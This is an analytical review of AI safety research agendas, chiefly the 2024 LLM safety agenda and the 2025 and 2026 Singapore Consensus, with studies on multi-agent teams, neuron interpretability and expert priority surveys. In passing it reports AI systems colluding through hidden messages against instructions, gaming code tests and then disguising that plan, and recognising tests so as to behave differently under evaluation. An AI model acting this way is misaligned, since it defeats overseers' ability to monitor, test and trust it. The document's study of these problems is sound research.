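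| | Multi-agent safety | Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together |
| | Safety and performance | Nobody knows how much performance safety must cost |
| Development and deployment methods | Pretraining | It produces misaligned models |
| | Fine-tuning | Its effects are unpredictable, and unwanted abilities may survive it |
| | Evaluations | Small changes in wording, or leaked test questions, distort scores |
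| | Interpretability | Explanations of a model's behaviour may not match its workings |
| | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Crafted inputs get around a model's restrictions |
| | Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupted training data can plant hidden behaviour |
| Sociotechnical challenges | Values | It is unclear whose values a model should follow |
| | Misuse | The same abilities serve good and bad purposes |
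| | Trustworthiness | Models can be biased and unreliable, and people may rely on them too much |
| | Socioeconomic effects | LLMs may disrupt jobs, education and development, and widen inequality |
| | Governance | Rules and institutions for LLMs are lacking |

Each challenge has several sub-challenges, for example five for multi-agent safety and 11 for interpretability. Anwar and colleagues give the background to each one, discuss earlier work and suggest directions for research. Each challenge ends with a numbered list of questions. Each of the more than 200 questions is meant to be about the size of a dissertation, because the main intended readers are junior researchers and newcomers looking for a topic.

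### From one agent to many

The multi-agent challenge concerns LLM agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. Its starting point is the game theory result that agents can all end up worse off when each does what is best for itself.

Suppose two farms use agents to manage pumps on the same well. If both agents pump sparingly, each farm earns 3. If one pumps heavily while the other holds back, the heavy user earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both pump heavily, each earns 2. An agent that serves only its own farm earns more by pumping heavily whatever the other agent does, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1. Both farms therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 3, although each agent did what its owner wanted.

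The five sub-challenges lead to questions 54 to 62:

- Training: models get little experience of other agents during training. Question 54 is how pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning shape an agent's behaviour in a group. Question 55 is how to test cooperation, perhaps by adapting existing benchmarks such as the card game Hanabi.
- Correlated failures: many agents share the same underlying model, so one attack may work on all of them. Question 56 is how to use this similarity to help agents cooperate, and question 57 is whether fine-tuning them to be more diverse would protect them.
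- Emergent abilities: a group may manage what no member could do alone. Question 58 includes "What worrisome capabilities are more likely to emerge in multi-agent contexts".
- Collusion: agents can hide messages in innocent-looking text, and in one experiment they did so even after instructions not to. Questions 59 to 61 cover tests for collusion, "watchdog" agents that detect it, and training to avoid it.
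- Borrowed methods: researchers have used contracts, reputation and punishment to make simpler agents cooperate. Question 62 is how to adapt these methods to LLMs, which have no explicit objective for them to work on.

Research could conclusively answer some of these questions. For example, one convincing experiment could show that groups of agents develop new abilities. But it is unclear when collusion would count as prevented, because Anwar and colleagues don't specify how rare it would have to become.

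### Teams that miss what one agent catches

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

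No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

This stays within $1,000 only if n is 14 or less, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases on that budget. Catching 95 percent of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. The share of cases caught shows where the agents chose to compromise.

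Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed in a second task, so a developer could not have predicted either result from the other. In that task, a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

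Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent scored 0.241 higher than the team on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 0.039, so the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap.

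That figure needs some caution. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, and it had access to the outcome of each run. This may have biased it towards finding negligence in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, the team with both changes scored 0.318 higher on safety than the ordinary team.

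The study narrows question 54. The same model did much better once someone was responsible for the whole, which shows that a model's training does not by itself determine how it behaves in a group. The study also supports the claim in the challenge's title, "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", at least for Claude. But these agents shared a goal, unlike the two farms' agents, and their failure looks more like that of office workers who each assume a colleague has checked. The questions about collusion and correlated failures remain open.

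### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Individual neurons, the small units that each output a number, are an obvious starting point but often respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

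For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the pairs of outputs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron reacts to all three, so nobody can interpret it in isolation. The network can still distinguish the concepts as long as they rarely occur together.

Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping concepts. Anwar and colleagues point out that the autoencoder can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it explains. In question 106, they ask whether researchers can "fully determine the causes" of the overlap and find scalable ways to deal with it.

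In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the mixing is mostly an illusion. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, about 90 percent of these outputs had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found just 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

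Cammarata's explanation is that neurons branch out from one concept to its neighbours. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a related claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it contributes "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent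 of the time or less. Cammarata's 90 percent is a share of neurons rather than cases, so the two figures support the same view but do not confirm each other.

In October, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The evidence has since become firmer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers accept, however, that some neurons do mix concepts.

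Model size remains an obstacle to explaining predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of the largest model therefore requires reading far more neurons than in the smallest, even if each one is clear.

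These results reframe question 106 more than they answer it, because it is based on the assumption that mixing is a serious obstacle whose causes need explaining. If Cammarata is right, researchers should instead ask how neurons acquire related functions, and how to read millions of neurons and follow their interactions. There are early signs that reading neurons would help with safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

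### Two hundred questions and no ranking

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their agenda is not exhaustive, and they don't attempt a full survey of any one area. They also note that turning a better scientific understanding of LLMs into practical recommendations would take further work.

The format works well for doctoral students. Each challenge is self-contained, so a student who knows game theory can go straight to the one on collusion, find the earlier work there and choose a question of manageable size.

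The agenda is much less help to a foundation that can pay for 20 dissertations. The foundation has to turn down nine-tenths of the questions, and the agenda doesn't rank them. The number of questions on each topic, such as 17 for interpretability and nine for multi-agent safety, is no guide either, because it may only reflect how finely the agenda divides each topic. The 2021 ratings were crude, but they gave funders specific judgments to accept or dispute.

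Putting the questions in order would also show which work has to come first. Anwar and colleagues observe that researchers had no standard test of whether a jailbreak succeeds, so each new paper used its own. Until such a test exists, nobody can properly compare the defences that other questions call for. A funder can find this dependency by reading closely, but has to check every pair of questions that might depend on each other.

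The best argument for leaving the list unranked is that useful results come from unexpected places. Cammarata's hypothesis came partly from re-examining an old image model, which a ranking by relevance to LLMs would have put near the bottom. This is a good reason to fund some unfashionable work, but a research group still has to decide what to do next year. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

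The agenda sets no dates and assigns no one responsibility for the work. Its discussion of interpretability comes closest to defining when a problem would be solved. There, Anwar and colleagues note the lack of efficient methods for producing faithful explanations that account for at least 95 percent of the variation in a model's behaviour on non-trivial tasks. A funder could turn that into a target by choosing the tasks and a deadline.

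### Who counts as a safety researcher?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is too narrowly defined when people treat it as mainly a matter of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In their view, this excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons and misleads the public about what the field does. It may also turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general.

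To show how broad the field already is, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including the 2015 paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction. The few papers directly about existential risk were in the smallest group.

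The review shows that much safety research has nothing to do with human extinction, but it can't show what share of the field that research makes up. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only those whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. They also acknowledge that the databases leave out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

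The 2024 agenda addresses part of the complaint by leaving out speculative problems and covering bias, privacy, jobs and inequality. Kasirzadeh was also one of its advisers. But the agenda covers only LLMs, which makes it narrower than the literature that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. Much of that literature concerns image classifiers, robots and other systems that learn to control machines, and the agenda includes little of this work.

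Putting social questions in a separate category also has a drawback. Anwar and colleagues insist that all LLMs are sociotechnical systems, meaning their safety depends on people and institutions as well as code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave open how to bring social and ethical considerations into technical research. The sepsis experiment shows why such considerations are hard to avoid. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, but the instructions never specified how much money catching a case is worth. An engineer can measure how far a team departs from that compromise, but hospitals, patients and whoever pays for the treatment would have to decide whether it was right.

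## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and its 2026 revision

The 2024 agenda came mostly from university researchers. The organisers of the Singapore Consensus instead brought together people from competing companies and rival countries to find research problems they all thought were worth working on.

An eight-member planning committee prepared the first draft of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Two members, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had co-written the 2015 paper. Another, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 33 governments backed. The committee drew on that review and on existing agendas, including the 2024 one and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. The final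 version followed several rounds of comments and revisions.

The contributors include staff of the three companies just named, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Chinese universities and research institutes, and government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea. They all took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers.

"Consensus" also has a fairly weak meaning here. SCAI's conference website, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes a need for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". People can agree that a problem deserves research without agreeing how serious it is. For example, experts disagreed about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Some thought this implausible within several years, and others thought it likely. Both groups could support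 research on it, since better evidence might settle the dispute. The published description of the process mentions no vote, so readers can't tell which items most contributors wanted and which merely met no objection.

Song and colleagues leave out AI policy and focus on general-purpose AI, systems that can perform many kinds of task or that developers can adapt to do so. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which supplied many of the examples in 2015.

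### Three areas and a blurred boundary

Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system's help. Risk assessment also raises problems of metrology, the science of measurement. A test should measure a real ability rather than skill at taking tests, and its results should hold outside the laboratory. Outside auditors also need secure ways to examine a company's model. Ideally, these would prevent the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing exactly which tests the auditor ran.

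Development covers specifying what a system should do, checking that this is what people need, building the system and verifying the result. One AI system found ways to pass tests of its code without solving the problems, and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. The training therefore did not fix the problem, and it made the system's written reasoning less useful as evidence.

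Researchers can also build "model organisms", deliberately flawed models on which to test safety methods. The 2021 roadmap had proposed a similar experiment.

Control covers monitoring a running system and intervening when necessary. An off-switch is one example, although a self-driving car that shuts down on a motorway still needs a way to stop safely. A harder problem is scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. Song and colleagues suggest combining several control methods and estimating how likely they are to succeed together. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same actions.

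The border between development and control depends on what counts as part of the system. A separate filter that blocks questions about bioweapons before they reach a language model belongs to development if the system includes the filter, and to control if the system is the language model alone. (The caption that gives this example mixes up the area numbers, but the definitions support this reading.) Two companies could therefore report the same work under different headings, so a comparison of their spending on "control" would mean little.

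### What remains of the 2015 scheme

Song and colleagues keep two of the 2015 paper's questions, "did I build the system right?" (verification) and "did I build the right system?" (validation). The 2015 paper called the second problem "validity", a word the Consensus uses for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Song and colleagues keep control as a heading but drop security. They place defences against malicious prompts under the development heading and protection against model theft partly under the control heading. Both documents quote Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned in 1994 that people would not accept autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

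Verification has changed the most since 2015, when it meant proving that a system had certain formal properties. The Consensus defines it as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, with formal proof as a special case. The broader definition is more realistic, because current proof methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. But it also makes it harder to tell when verification is finished. The 2015 paper's only clear criterion was a complete proof, which doesn't apply to most of what the Consensus calls verification, where researchers can always ask for one more test.

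### Why would rivals share?

In the Consensus, Song and colleagues also argue that developers would benefit from sharing some safety work even with competitors, and they call such work an "area of mutual interest". They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management practices fail. They argue that such information gives competitors little advantage, while accidents and misuse harm everyone.

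Whether sharing pays depends on its cost. Suppose an accident at either of two companies costs both of them $100 million, because customers lose trust in AI. Each company knows something that would reduce the other's chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. If one company shares what it knows, each gains 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million on average, but the company that shares also loses some competitive advantage. With these invented numbers, one company's net gain in millions of dollars is:

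| Cost of sharing | It alone shares | Only its rival shares | Both share | Neither shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | −7 | 5 | −2 | 0 |

At a cost of 2, each company does better by sharing, whether or not the other does. The argument from mutual interest applies to this case. At a cost of 8, both companies would gain if both shared, but each does better by keeping quiet, so they need an agreement and a way to check that both keep it. The two farms drawing on the same well are in the same position. At a cost of 12, even an agreement isn't worthwhile.

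The argument works well for incident records that reveal little about a company's technology. It is less useful for research in the middle row, where self-interest isn't enough and the Consensus leaves out the policy that might help. Technical work could still help, and the 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets.

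The claim that no organisation benefits from an AI incident is too strong, because after a widely reported failure some customers may switch to a rival instead of giving up on AI. If the rival would gain $20 million from the accident, sharing that helps prevent it is against the rival's financial interest, even when the sharing itself is free.

The aircraft comparison has limits too. Governments investigate crashes and require companies to report many faults, so Boeing and Airbus don't share safety information purely out of self-interest. The 2021 roadmap also cited Boeing's shortcuts on the 737 MAX as an example of competition undermining safety.

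Song and colleagues make an exception for methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability may want to warn others, but these methods could be too sensitive to share. The exception covers part of their own agenda, because they also call for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities in tests. Evaluators need such methods to rule out a capability. Rivals can share test results more safely than the methods, but the recipients then have to trust results they can't reproduce.

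### The 2026 edition

A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and the revised text came out in July. Its contributors include staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appeared on the 2025 list.

Bengio and colleagues add societal resilience as a fourth area because they think growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention is not enough. This is partly a reorganisation, since the 2025 edition already covered resilience briefly under control, alongside tools for tracing AI-generated content and identifying AI agents online. These tools are now in the fourth area, together with incident response and faster repair of software flaws. The area overlaps with what the 2021 roadmap called systemic safety.

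Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, also have their own section. Users can remove the filters around such a model or retrain it, and its developer can't recall it. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that works only on closed models may therefore delay misuse by a year or less.

In 2025, a few dozen steps of further training could often undo the best protections against tampering. The 2026 edition reports that the best methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and several hundred steps is still not many. Filtering training data looks more promising. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later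 as models protected by methods applied after training. Nobody yet knows which other capabilities this works for.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents:

- Design and development: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability.
- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
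- Operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Some of these are easier to apply than others, and multi-agent systems are still being researched. The companion report divides responsibility among developers, organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. This is a small step towards naming owners, as an engineering roadmap does, although the report identifies kinds of organisation rather than particular ones.

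The 2026 edition also groups its priorities under seven policy topics, such as cyber misuse, mental health and open-weight models. This makes it easier for a government department to find relevant research, but the topics aren't ranked. Bengio and colleagues say better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical "on the timescale of several months". They are unusually specific about the urgency, but they don't say what evaluators should achieve by then.

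The Singapore Consensus also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On child sexual abuse material, for instance, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A research agenda that excludes policy can do little about that obstacle.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, Song and colleagues reported growing evidence that AI systems could evade oversight, but judged current capabilities insufficient for loss of control. The 2026 edition keeps that judgment and adds that control-undermining capabilities and behaviours are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The two statements are compatible, because a model can spoil a test without being able to escape human control. For example, if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, good test results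 are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

This had already affected at least one evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, found that Claude 4.6's outputs often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published more evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A model that also considered this during ordinary work would get a high score too, so the figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests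 from ordinary work.

It matters more whether suspecting a test changes what the model does. Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts from its audit, using evidence from inside Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of them, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed or whether they became safer.

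Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Tests that models can't easily recognise are therefore a plausible area of mutual interest for developers in both countries.

### Agreement or ranking?

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to rate areas of technical research, which the Consensus does not do. The survey closed more than seven weeks before the first Singapore meeting. It divided technical research into 105 areas, starting from the 2024 agenda's list. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate areas they knew well, 53 did so.

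Respondents gave each area two ratings from 1 to 5. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages. The top six areas were as follows, with the number of ratings in brackets:

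| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
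| Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, its average would have been 4.33 and its product 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth. The average respondent rated only about five areas, so different people rated different topics, and specialists may overrate their own. Multiplying the averages has the same problem as multiplying the 2021 ratings.

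The broad pattern is more believable. Most of the top areas involve testing or monitoring, and the two with the most ratings, monitoring agents and detecting hidden capabilities, are also priorities in the 2026 Consensus. But the question favoured work that can show results within two years, so the ranking is a poor guide for a government with $500 million to spend. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, perhaps because it needs more money or time.

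O'Brien and colleagues note that neither the Consensus nor the 2024 agenda explicitly ranks research directions. Ranking might have made agreement harder in Singapore, since contributors whose fields ranked low would have had reason to object. But the organisers could have kept the agreed list and asked participants to rate each item anonymously. More than 100 people attended each meeting, about twice as many as answered the survey. Publishing the spread of their ratings would have shown where the consensus was strong.

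Much of the commentary on the Consensus is favourable or descriptive. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on an OECD website, gives the Singaporean hosts' view, and The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* is a news summary. The survey's remark about ranking is one of the few independent criticisms.

There is also little evidence that the Consensus has had practical effects. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it as a further source for setting research and funding priorities, but that doesn't show that it has changed any funding. The safety institutes of Singapore and Korea have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during routine work, and people from 14 countries took part in a Singaporean exercise to find similar leaks. Summaries of both projects appear on the same website as Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research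 Priorities* (2026), and both are the kind of shared testing that the Consensus recommends, but neither fact shows that the Consensus led to them.
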